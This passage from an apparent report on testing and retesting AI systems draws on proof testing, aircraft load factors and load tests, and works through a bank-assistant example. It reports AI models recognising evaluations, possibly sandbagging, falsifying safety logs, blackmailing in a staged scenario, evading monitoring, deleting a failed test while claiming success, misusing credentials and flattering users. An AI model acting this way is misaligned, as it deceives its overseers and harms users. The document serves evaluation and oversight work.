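$$\text{test: }0.8\times1\%+0.2\times10\%=2.8\%,\qquad \text{use: }0.1\times1\%+0.9\times10\%=9.1\%.$$

If the model failed equally often whether or not it recognised a test, recognition would not distort the results. Readers of a test result therefore need to know how much recognition changes behaviour, and in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of either. The card does report that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked a suspicion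 of testing to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

A single total can also combine suspicions that affect a model's behaviour differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends that testers report which kind of test a model suspects, because a model that suspects a test of its abilities may behave differently from one that suspects a test of its safety. On a test of dangerous abilities, a model could look safer by doing badly. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible in its 2026 risk report, and that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

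Training makes the figures harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training o3 against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, cut the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4%, but warns that the model's growing recognition of tests may have affected the result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 near the end of its capabilities training with the released version, in a scenario that tempts a model to falsify safety logs. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the released model had stopped reasoning about graders or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

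### The case against contrived scenarios

Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute make the opposite criticism. They argue that many reports of scheming come from elaborate fictions that push a model towards the behaviour the researchers then report. In a well-known example, a model discovers that an employee is having an affair and uses this for blackmail. The researchers who wrote the scenario acknowledged that it closed off the model's other ways to reach its goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often a model would do so in a company's real email system.

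They also suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better, it may waver between the two, and nobody would consider that dangerous. Wavering between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down might have the same cause. Many studies lack such a control, so readers cannot tell a harmful tendency from confusion over contradictory instructions.

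The criticism is strongest against estimates of frequency. If the bank claims that its assistant fails at most once in 100,000 ordinary questions, a failure in a far-fetched drama is barely relevant. But if it claims that no instructions will make the assistant reveal one customer's data to another, a single failure refutes the claim, however contrived the test. The criticism also applies to successes, because perfect behaviour in an implausible story is little evidence of how a model will behave in a plausible one.

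Some misbehaviour also occurs outside staged tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% and of misrepresenting success in roughly another 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. The study provides good evidence about false reports in everyday programming but none about blackmail.

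### Why extreme scenarios give themselves away

The rarity of a scenario is itself a clue that it is a test, and better staging cannot remove that clue. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's conversations is a test, and that a certain kind of emergency appears in one in 100 tests but only one in ten million real conversations. A billion conversations would then include about 10,000 staged emergencies and 100 real ones. A model that had learned these proportions would correctly estimate a 99% chance that such an emergency was staged, even if every detail were perfect.

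However, it would draw the same conclusion in the 100 real emergencies. If the staged and real cases contain the same clues, the model has no way to behave well in one and badly in the other, so the test result also applies to real cases. The tester therefore has to avoid any clue that a real case would lack, such as an invented company whose emails all date from the same afternoon, but does not have to convince the model that the scenario is real. Checking for such clues requires real cases for comparison, and few or none exist for most extreme conditions.

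Recorded traffic rarely contains extreme conditions. In a sample of 1.3 million conversations, the size of OpenAI's replay study, an emergency that occurs once in ten million conversations would have an 88% chance of not appearing. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in Zhang's 8,600 sessions could still occur in as many as one session in 2,900. Operators also try to prevent extreme situations, and when safeguards block an agent's action, the records don't show what it would have done next. Conditions that have never occurred, such as a new kind of financial panic, are missing from the records however large the sample.

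### What the remedies cost

With more realistic scenarios, testers can still choose extreme conditions, but the scenarios take a lot of work to maintain because each generation of models may detect flaws that the previous one missed. Basing scenarios on real events helps. After pausing internal use of a model that runs for long periods, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had observed, and it reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

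Testers who replay real traffic gain realism but give up the choice of conditions. Replays are also less realistic for agents, because the simulated tools may contradict the original record. Testers can make a replayed conversation more extreme, for example by raising a payment from $100 to $10 million, but every change can introduce a detail that does not fit the rest.

OpenAI also gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. They change a task, observe the model's response and adjust their next attempt. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. An auditor can test conditions that don't occur in ordinary traffic, but how often it finds a failure depends on how hard it tries to cause one, so its results are open to the same criticism as other contrived scenarios.

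The closest equivalent of Europe's road test is an unannounced test in service. Bank employees could pose as customers, ask the live assistant what it costs to close an account, and compare the answer with its reply to a neutral question. If 300 such conversations produced no discrepancy, the failure rate for customers like these would probably be below 1%. The assistant would run with its real instructions and tools, which would remove most of the clues an artificial environment gives. The employees would still need accounts with a believable history, and an assistant able to move money would need limits on what it could do during the test.

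The bank cannot use the live service to test extreme conditions, such as a panic in which thousands of people try to close their accounts at once, without putting real customers at risk. It can run the test safely in a copy of the service, but the assistant may then be able to tell that the customers are not real.

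## Retesting at intervals and after changes

An unannounced test shows only how the bank's assistant behaved that day. If the supplier updates the model the next morning, or a bank employee rewords the instructions, the assistant's honesty is once again assumed rather than tested. Engineers in the oil and chemical industries have a similar problem with safety devices that sit idle for years, and have worked out how the interval between tests affects the risk.

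### The arithmetic of proof tests

Some pipes have a valve that has to close if the pressure gets too high. The valve normally stays open, so if it rusts in place, nobody notices until the pressure rises. A proof test is a periodic test that reveals such hidden faults, in this case by closing the valve. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, engineers calculate the average probability that such a device will fail when needed.

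Suppose hidden dangerous faults appear at a rate of $L$ per hour, and the operator tests the valve every $T$ hours and repairs any fault at once. The chance of a fault between two tests is about $LT$. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}\approx LT\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{LT}{2}.$$

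With two faults per million hours and a yearly test, this is $0.000002\times 8{,}760/2\approx 0.0088$, or slightly less than one failure in 100 emergencies.

The formula assumes a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen define this as a test whose conditions match those of a real emergency, which reveals every hidden fault without causing new ones, and after which repairs leave the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but sometimes close enough to reality. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Testing and Maintenance* that nobody would want to test the fire detectors on an offshore platform by starting a fire. The UK's Health and Safety Executive gives other reasons why tests are imperfect in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. A test would destroy some components, such as the powder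 canisters that suppress explosions, and testing others would expose workers to toxic or flammable materials.

Engineers allow for this with the proof test coverage $c$, the share of hidden faults that the test reveals. The other faults stay until an overhaul renews the device, which happens every $O$ hours, or until an emergency exposes them. The formula becomes

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}\approx\frac{c\,LT}{2}+\frac{(1-c)\,LO}{2}.$$

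If the yearly test finds 80% of faults and the overhaul comes every ten years, the result is $0.0070+0.0175\approx 0.025$. More than two thirds of this comes from faults that the test can't find. Testing every month would lower the figure only to 0.018, but a yearly test that found 95% of faults would lower it to 0.013.

Closing a valve fully often means shutting down the plant, so some operators also run a partial test that moves the valve 15% or 20% of the way. This shows whether the valve is stuck but not whether it closes tightly. Rausand and Lundteigen note that operators use partial tests either to improve safety or to save money by doing full tests less often. A developer who runs a short automatic test after every change to a model can likewise use it to improve safety or to save money by running the longer tests, which need human judges, less often.

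### Gas cylinders and aircraft

Corrosion weakens a steel gas cylinder gradually, so it makes sense to retest it at regular intervals. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for requalification of specification cylinders* (2014) requires common steel cylinders to be tested at five thirds of their service pressure every 5, 10 or 12 years, depending on their contents and use. The regulations also require a retest, regardless of the schedule, if a cylinder has overheated or been damaged in an accident.

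In aviation, a single fault found in service can lead to checks on a whole fleet. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that probably exists or could develop in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every aircraft concerned.

The 737 MAX shows that a directive's effect depends on what it orders. Nine days after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA directed operators to add a procedure for unwanted movements of the tail surface to their flight manuals. This still relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly, the assumption that had just failed. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed four months later. A November 2020 directive required new flight control software, a test of the sensors and a check flight before each aircraft returned to service.

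A company that supplies a language model could treat a fault the same way, by telling every customer which version has it and what to retest, because a fault that one customer finds very probably affects the others too.

### What changes when the weights do not

The bank's claim is about a whole system and the questions customers ask it, and these change even when the model doesn't. If nobody alters the model's weights or the software around them, the model will assign the same probabilities to the same text in ten years.

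| What changes | How the bank would find out | When to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's instructions, fee table or tools | It makes the change itself | Before the change goes live |
| The supplier's model, or the software that runs it | From an announcement, if there is one | After an announcement, and at fixed intervals |
| Customers and their questions | Slowly, from its records | At fixed intervals, with recent questions |
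| Known attacks | When someone publishes one or tries it on the bank | After publication, and at fixed intervals |

The supplier's changes are the hardest for the bank to control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that suppliers may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume the configuration it tested will stay the same. The bank can ask for a fixed version, but the supplier will eventually withdraw it.

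The proof-test formula carries over if $L$ stands for the rate of harmful changes. Suppose two changes a year damage the assistant's honesty without anyone noticing, and a monthly test finds each one so that the bank can repair it. The property is then broken for

$$\frac{2\times\frac{1}{12}}{2}=\frac{1}{12}\approx 8\%$$

of the time, or about one month a year. This is nearly ten times the valve's figure, although the bank tests twelve times as often, because harmful changes come more than 100 times as often as faults in the valve. Weekly tests would reduce it to 2%. If the monthly test missed one harmful change in five, and those changes stayed until a yearly review, the property would be broken about a quarter of the time.

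A small monthly test can also miss a small change. With 300 pairs of questions, the bank has a 95% chance of noticing that the assistant now lies to 1% of customers. If the assistant lies to only one customer in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%. To check against its actual limit, the bank would have to repeat the full test of 300,000 pairs every month.

A more basic difference between the valve and the assistant is how often each faces a demand. A proof test is meant to find a fault before an emergency does, so HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a rule of thumb that the number of demands expected between two tests should be far below one. Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that the related standard IEC 61511 counts a safety function as "low demand" only if it faces at most one demand a year. The assistant may face thousands a day. Customers will almost always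 encounter a fault before the next test finds it, so retesting mainly limits how long the fault lasts.

Frequent use would make up for this if customers reported every failure. A valve that fails to close in an emergency is hard to overlook, but a customer who is charged an inflated fee may pay it, so the fault can go unnoticed through thousands of demands. Proof testing is much better suited to some other parts of an AI system, such as a switch that cuts off a runaway agent. The switch might be needed once in several years, and the operator can test it every month.

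Engineer Live's *Matthew Morton discusses the importance of carrying out safety instrumented function proof testing* explains that a proof test checks for hidden faults that engineers identified earlier in the system's life and does not revalidate the whole system. A model update can introduce a kind of failure that nobody had identified, so a proof test alone could miss it.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

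On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later the company published an account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

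OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

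OpenAI's automated tests barely covered this fault, so running them more often would have made no difference. The testers' unease was better evidence, though nobody could quantify it. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy to its release evaluations and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without clear figures.

OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. An answer that is irritating in a conversation about a business plan can be dangerous to someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI would therefore have needed a new test even if it had not changed the model.

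The sycophantic version was in full use for only about four days because many users noticed the flattery and complained. A fault that was harder to notice could have lasted much longer.

### Unchanged models with worse answers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. In its 17 September report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traced the decline to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs its models.

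The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how servers share their load made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

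The other two faults began on 25 August. One was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. The other began when a change to the code that selects the next piece of text triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the computer chips. As a result, the software sometimes dropped the most probable piece before choosing.

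Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look inconsistent. Anthropic fixed the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

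These were quality failures, and Anthropic did not report that they had made Claude less safe. But software that selects the wrong piece of text could in principle turn a refusal into an answer. A bank that retested only when its supplier announced a new version would have had no reason to test that month.

Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Continuous tests in production can catch routing errors that tests on a separate machine would miss. But more sensitive tests usually raise more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of years will have at least one, and staff may start to dismiss the alarms.

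### Tests by date and tests by event

According to Lundteigen and Rausand, operators of safety devices have mostly tested and maintained them on a fixed schedule, but now tend to do so based on the equipment's condition where they can. People who test AI systems are discussing a similar change.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed models that estimate AI's risks to society. The participants did not agree on how often to update these risk models, but they generally agreed that updates should follow substantive changes in the evidence and not fixed dates alone. Examples included the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result and the failure of a core assumption. A purely fixed schedule can be too slow when conditions change quickly and can waste effort when they are stable.

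This requires knowing which assumptions to watch. The participants suggested recording every assumption with its evidence and the level of confidence in it, then monitoring incident databases, usage logs and reports of new threats for signs that an assumption no longer holds. This is expert opinion on risk models, not a measured comparison of testing schedules, but the reasoning also applies to safety tests.

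A test triggered by an event is run only if somebody notices the event. Proof tests exist because some faults give no sign. At Anthropic, the change that spread the first fault was a routine adjustment that few people would have put on a list of triggers. Only testing on fixed dates protects against changes that nobody notices or thinks important, which is a good reason to use it alongside event-triggered tests. HSE also lists periodic testing and the management of change as separate items of good practice.

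Testing on fixed dates relies on the assumption that nothing important happens between tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises an example of this. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers, who spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, noted that the company sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level.

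This assumption depends on how fast capabilities grow. A margin that covers six months of progress lasts only three months if progress doubles in speed. The reviewers' main concern was that the company is trying to build some of the abilities that would invalidate its argument, because a model that understands its own situation is a more useful product. They wanted the argument to list the behaviours that would invalidate it. Observing any one of them could then trigger a retest well before the next scheduled date.

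### Evidence with an expiry date

In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes keeping a record, for each piece of evidence, of the exact configuration that produced it, including the model, instructions, tools, permissions and data. The record would also include a review date, a possible expiry date and a list of the components on which the evidence depends. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence would depend on the size of the change and the importance of the component.

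| Importance of the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support existing use until a deadline, but it cannot justify giving the system more authority. If evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved.

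Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. In 60 forced attempts, no refund above the limit goes through. A major change to the model invalidates this result and requires retesting whether the agent can reveal one customer's data to another. The change doesn't affect a drill that measures how quickly staff detect a problem, because the drill doesn't depend on the model. The operator can therefore keep part of its evidence after each update.

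In addition to these triggers, the default schedule sets regular intervals for checks. For the systems that need the closest monitoring, staff would check automatic signals daily, retest safeguards monthly and renew the permission to operate at least every 90 days. For the least critical systems, most of these intervals are a year.

Srivastava, an independent researcher working alone, describes the intervals as illustrative and states that nobody has validated the framework in practice. Judging the size of a change is also harder than it looks in the table. An operator would probably call one new line in the instructions a patch, yet one such line stopped most of Claude Fable 5.2's cheating in peralice's experiment. The framework also doesn't model how many small patches can add up to a major change.

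The most serious gap occurs when the operator leaves a component off the list. If the bank records that its evidence depends on the model and the instructions, but doesn't think of the supplier's servers, a change to those servers won't trigger a retest. Evidence records therefore need an expiry date, even if nothing has triggered a retest.

### What laws and policies require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI bases retesting on both events and dates. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. A developer that signs it must tell the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make this reasoning no longer hold.

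The developer must update its report if something seriously undermines that reasoning, such as further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or evidence that earlier evaluations were not valid. If the change is deliberate, the developer must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed. A developer that relied on this exception could miss a hidden decline, because it would need to test the model to know that nothing had changed.

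US states rely more on fixed intervals. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. An auditor can check that a company followed its own procedures without running the model, so an annual audit does not necessarily include a retest. The laws' effect on safety will depend partly on whether auditors look at new test results.

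Developers' policies vary. Under its policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a new assessment when a significant change in how a model is deployed means the earlier one no longer applies.

Words such as "significant" and "substantially" let the developer decide which changes require retesting. OpenAI expected the sycophantic GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a rule that applied only to significant changes might not have covered it. A safer rule would require the developer to run a short test after every change and use the result to decide whether a full test is necessary.

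These duties also apply only to the developers of advanced models, not to their customers. The duties don't cover the bank's instructions, fee table or tools, so if the bank doesn't retest the complete assistant, probably nobody will.

### When retesting spoils the test

The more often a developer uses a test, the less its results may mean. Questions can leak into training data, so that the model learns the right answers to them without becoming safer. Even without a leak, developers who check their score on the test every month will tend to keep the changes that raise it, whether or not they make the model safer. The model may also learn to recognise the test.

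Proof tests have a milder version of this problem. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a test can create faults by stressing the device or through mistakes in returning it to service. But a model, unlike a valve, can get better at passing the test while staying just as likely to fail in an emergency, much as the defended Go programs learned to beat known attackers and still lost to new ones.

This objection applies to reusing the same questions, and testers can avoid much of the problem by writing new ones. The bank could keep 300 old questions, so that it can compare results from month to month, and add 300 new ones each time from recent conversations. If the assistant passes all the old questions and fails nine of the new ones, the old set has probably lost its value. Were both sets equally hard for the assistant, the chance that all nine failures would fall among the new questions would be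 about

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9\approx 0.2\%.$$

The difference could also mean that customers have begun to ask harder questions. Either way, the result on the new questions better predicts how the assistant will treat customers next month.

Keeping test questions secret also helps, and the MASK researchers keep 500 examples private. A developer can have one team write the tests and another train the model, and tell the second team only which kinds of failure occurred. Customers have less control, because every question they send to a supplier's model passes through the supplier's computers. The bank's contract should therefore forbid the supplier to train on the bank's test questions, and the bank should still replace them regularly in case the supplier trains on them anyway.

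## Tests beyond expected load

Testing the bank's assistant on new questions from recent conversations shows how it handles an ordinary month, but gives little idea of how much worse conditions could get before something fails. Engineers in several fields find this out by testing past the worst load they expect.

### The aircraft rule

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines an aircraft's limit load as the greatest load that its structure should meet in service. For transport aircraft, engineers multiply this by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, under a section called *Factor of safety* whose wording hasn't changed since 1970. *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires the structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The three-second minimum doesn't apply to dynamic tests that imitate the real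 load. Between the two loads, a wing may bend permanently as long as it doesn't break.

In February 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke in such a test at about 1.45 times the limit load, just short of the requirement. A test that stopped at the limit load would have shown only that the wing survived. Airbus strengthened the wing, and the regulators accepted calculations instead of a second test.

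The extra half allows for rougher weather than anyone predicted and for aircraft weaker than the one tested. It also lets a single test support a far lower failure probability than the rule of three would allow. Suppose the strength of wings of one design follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the mean, and one wing survives 1.5 times the limit load. If the mean strength were below 1.386 times the limit load, a wing would pass that test less than 5% of the time. Taking 1.386 as the mean, the limit load lies

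$$\frac{1.386-1}{0.05\times1.386}\approx5.57$$

standard deviations below it, so about one wing in 80 million would be too weak. By the rule of three, tests at the limit load would need 240 million wings to support the same figure.

The test is strong evidence almost entirely because the variation between wings is known. If the standard deviation were 10%, the same test would support a figure of only one in 80.

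### Heat, recessions and broken servers

In accelerated life testing, engineers run a component under harsher conditions so that it wears out sooner. For many electronic parts they use heat, and calculate how much faster the part ages with the Arrhenius equation:

$$\text{acceleration}=\exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right].$$

Here $E$ is the energy that the damaging chemical or physical process needs, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. If $E$ is 0.7 electronvolts, a part that normally runs at 55°C ages 78 times as fast at 125°C, so 1,000 hours of testing represent about nine years of use. If a different process with an $E$ of 0.5 electronvolts causes the failures, the same test represents only two and a half years. At a high enough temperature the solder melts, which shows nothing about ageing at 55°C.

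Regulators stress-test banks by imagining a severe recession, estimating each bank's losses and calculating whether it would have enough capital left. The results apply only to that scenario, which can be severe in one respect and mild in another. The US Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 combined high unemployment with very low interest rates. A deeper recession with the same low rates would not have tested banks against rising rates. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to these tests, failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

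Fault injection means breaking part of a computer network on purpose. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers while engineers are at work and can respond. This shows whether the remaining servers take over as planned, but not how often servers fail by themselves, because the engineers choose how many to shut down.

### Three premises

An overload test is evidence about ordinary use if three premises hold:

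1. Testers can order loads from light to heavy.
2. A system that survives a heavier load will also survive a lighter one.
3. The same mechanism causes failure at both loads.

A steel beam nearly meets all three, although repeated light loads can eventually crack a beam that would survive one heavy load. AI systems meet them less well.

| Variable | How testers can order it | Why passing the harsher test may not be enough |
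|---|---|---|
| Pressure | By the money at stake or the number of attempts | A model may refuse a blatant bribe and give in to a polite hint |
| Context length | By the amount of text | Software may cut the longest texts, including the passage that would have misled the model |
| Task duration | By hours or steps | A model may ask for help on a long task and guess on a short one |
| Traffic | By simultaneous requests | An operator may add servers only once traffic is very high |

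Context length, duration and traffic can be measured in numbers, but pressure is harder to rank because it comes in different kinds. A $10,000 bonus is more tempting than a $1,000 one, but nobody can say whether either puts more pressure on a model than a distressed user does.

The second premise is the weakest for AI. Amazon's Nova models did better against attacks over several turns than against single prompts, which gives reason to doubt the premise, although the two sets of attacks also differed in other ways. A model may also behave well in an extreme scenario because it recognises that it is being tested. Without this premise, finding no failures at one level sets no bound on the failure rate at any other, so testers have to test each level separately.

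Counting attempts avoids the problem, because an attacker who defeats a model within ten attempts has also defeated it within 15. Gray Swan's published rates for hidden instructions count any success within 15 attacks, so they can't be lower than its rates for fewer attacks would be. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

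The third premise matters most when a developer fixes a fault that the test found. Suppose an assistant reveals private data after 500 messages because the software has dropped the assistant's original instructions to save space. Restoring the instructions fixes that fault but doesn't stop a user from persuading the assistant to reveal the same data after 20 messages.

### Safety checks lost in traffic

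Overload testing applies to AI systems most directly when the load is traffic, because ordinary software handles much of it. A server that runs a language model keeps a cache of the text it has already processed for each user. When many people use the server at once, the cache fills up and the software has to clear some of it. *The Concurrency Cliff is a Memory Limit*, by Momento, a company that sells caching services, describes a test that raised the load from 1 to 48 simultaneous sessions. If a session's cached text had been cleared by its twelfth turn, the server had to process up to about 12,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) again. Momento measured the delay this caused but did not study safety.

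In late 2026, a load test reportedly showed that a busy server can drop safety checks as well as slow down. Reflection AI, an AI developer, ran the test with the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models. The figures come second-hand from AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026), the notes to a software-testing podcast. With 64 simultaneous users, the server dropped 18.38% of safety checks under its standard way of clearing memory. With protected memory handling, it dropped none in six hours while producing 59.95 million tokens.

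The strength of the clean result depends on the number of checks, which the notes don't give. If there was one check for every 1,000 tokens, there were about 60,000 checks, and by the rule of three the server could still miss one in 20,000. The notes also give no results for fewer than 64 users, so the losses may have begun well below that number.

A test that gave the safety monitor one conversation at a time could easily have missed this fault, because accuracy scores don't count checks that never run. The danger to users depends on what the service does when a result is missing. If it sends the answer anyway, nearly a fifth of answers go out unchecked. If it withholds the answer, the fault disrupts service instead, which is safer for questions about nerve agents but could harm someone asking for urgent medical help. AI in Testing Daily recommends confirming that an application stops safely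 when a check times out.

The cache can also fail without dropping any checks. *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare in October 2026, disclosed that a configuration mismatch had triggered a bug in SGLang and exposed parts of one request's cache to other requests. Cloudflare attributed the exposure to the mismatch and not to heavy traffic, but a test with only one user would have had no other user's data to expose. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes a related fault, in which software reuses a slot in memory while something still refers to its old contents. This fault produces wrong output rather than slow output and does not show up on a single 8,000-token prompt.

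*Smaller, faster, safer* describes a check Cloudflare has built against such errors. The software gives each page of the cache a tag that changes when the page is put to a new use. Before reading a page, the software compares its tag with the one expected for the request, and aborts the request if they differ.

Natural mistakes can take a long time to appear, so engineers can test such a check by inserting bugs on purpose, which is called fault injection. *KVGuard* (2026) introduces a similar checker and tests it on both real cache bugs and bugs the researchers inserted. As with failures planted to test a judge, a good result on inserted bugs is evidence only about similar bugs.

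### A graded test

A graded test raises one variable in steps and measures the failure rate at each step, while a single overload test gives only one pass or failure. The measured rates also show whether the second premise holds over the range tested.

Suppose the bank wants to know how many customers its assistant can serve at once before quotes start to go out without the check against the fee table. In its busiest ordinary hour there are 200 simultaneous customers. Before testing, the bank sets a limit of one unchecked quote in 1,000, or 0.1%. It then simulates customers in a copy of the service and collects 30,000 quotes at each level. The results might look like this:

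| Simultaneous customers | Unchecked quotes in 30,000 | Measured rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0.01% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.007% | 0.02% |
| 600 | 12 | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 800 | 45 | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 2% | 2.1% |

The rate exceeds the limit somewhere between 600 and 800 customers. The bank should report that range along with the highest level that met the limit, which is three times its ordinary peak. Testing at 650, 700 and 750 would narrow the range. The bounds assume independent failures, but a full cache may cause many failures within a few seconds, so the bank should repeat the test at each level on different days to see how much the failure counts vary.

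Load has to be increased in small steps near the point where the system's performance starts to decline. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B NIM Performance* gives speeds for a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The model took 16 milliseconds to begin answering with one request, 179 with 100 simultaneous requests and 983 with 250. If a service allowed half a second for an answer, the model would typically respond in time at 100 requests and too late at 250, but these three measurements can't show where the change occurs. The model also completed about 6% less work per second at 250 requests than at 100.

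The bank also has to confirm that the load reaches the part it wants to test. Helix's *We Doubled Our Inference Throughput by Reading a Log Line* describes a test that sent 256 simultaneous requests to eight copies of a model and took the resulting speed as the system's maximum. A memory setting had limited each copy to 12 requests at a time, so only 96 ran at once and the other 160 queued. A safety test on that system would have reported a result for 256 simultaneous requests, although the model never handled more than 96 at once.

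Each level should last long enough for slow problems to develop. Three seconds is enough for a wing, but a queue like the one that held up Waymo's cars can take much longer to build. After the highest level, the bank should return to 200 customers and measure the failure rate again, because a backlog could keep it high after the surge has passed.

The same design works for testing honesty under pressure. The bank could raise the fee it would earn from a lie, from $30 to $300 and then to $3,000, while keeping everything else in the conversation the same. It should also include small amounts, in case the assistant lies for a trivial fee but not for a large one.

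### What a margin of three means

The bank would learn that, in the copy and with these simulated customers, traffic could triple before the rate of unchecked quotes passed the limit. This would help it decide when to buy more servers, and repeating the test after each update would show whether the margin was shrinking.

The margin doesn't give the probability that traffic will triple. Aircraft engineers base their estimate of the limit load on decades of measurements of gusts and manoeuvres. The bank has only its own records, and in a panic 20 times as many customers as usual might try to close their accounts in an hour. A margin of three in traffic also isn't equivalent to a margin of three in conversation length. The aircraft margin of 1.5 depends on knowing how much structures and loads vary, and nobody has comparable knowledge about a language model's honesty.

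A margin for one variable also applies only while the other variables stay as they were in the test. Longer conversations take up more of the cache, so if the simulated customers sent five messages each and real ones send 50 during a crisis, the system may fail well below 600 customers. The bank could repeat the test with long conversations, but that would still not test whether the assistant lies or the fee table is right.

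For traffic, at least, the bank can prevent the overload instead of predicting how likely it is. Aircraft stay within their limit loads partly because pilots observe limits on speed and weight. The bank could likewise admit at most 600 customers at a time and ask the rest to wait, provided it has tested that the waiting list works when thousands of people join at once.

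## Formal proof, independent safeguards and safety cases

The limit of 600 customers at a time is simple enough that the bank can prove it holds. Suppose a program keeps a count that starts at zero and admits a customer only if the count is below 600. If the count is at most 600 before someone arrives or leaves, it is at most 600 afterwards, so no sequence of arrivals and departures can push it higher, which no number of load tests could establish. The proof assumes that the program handles one arrival at a time. If two servers both read a count of 599 and each admits a customer, there will be 601.

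Formal verification is the use of such proofs to show that a system meets a precise specification.

### Proofs about neural networks

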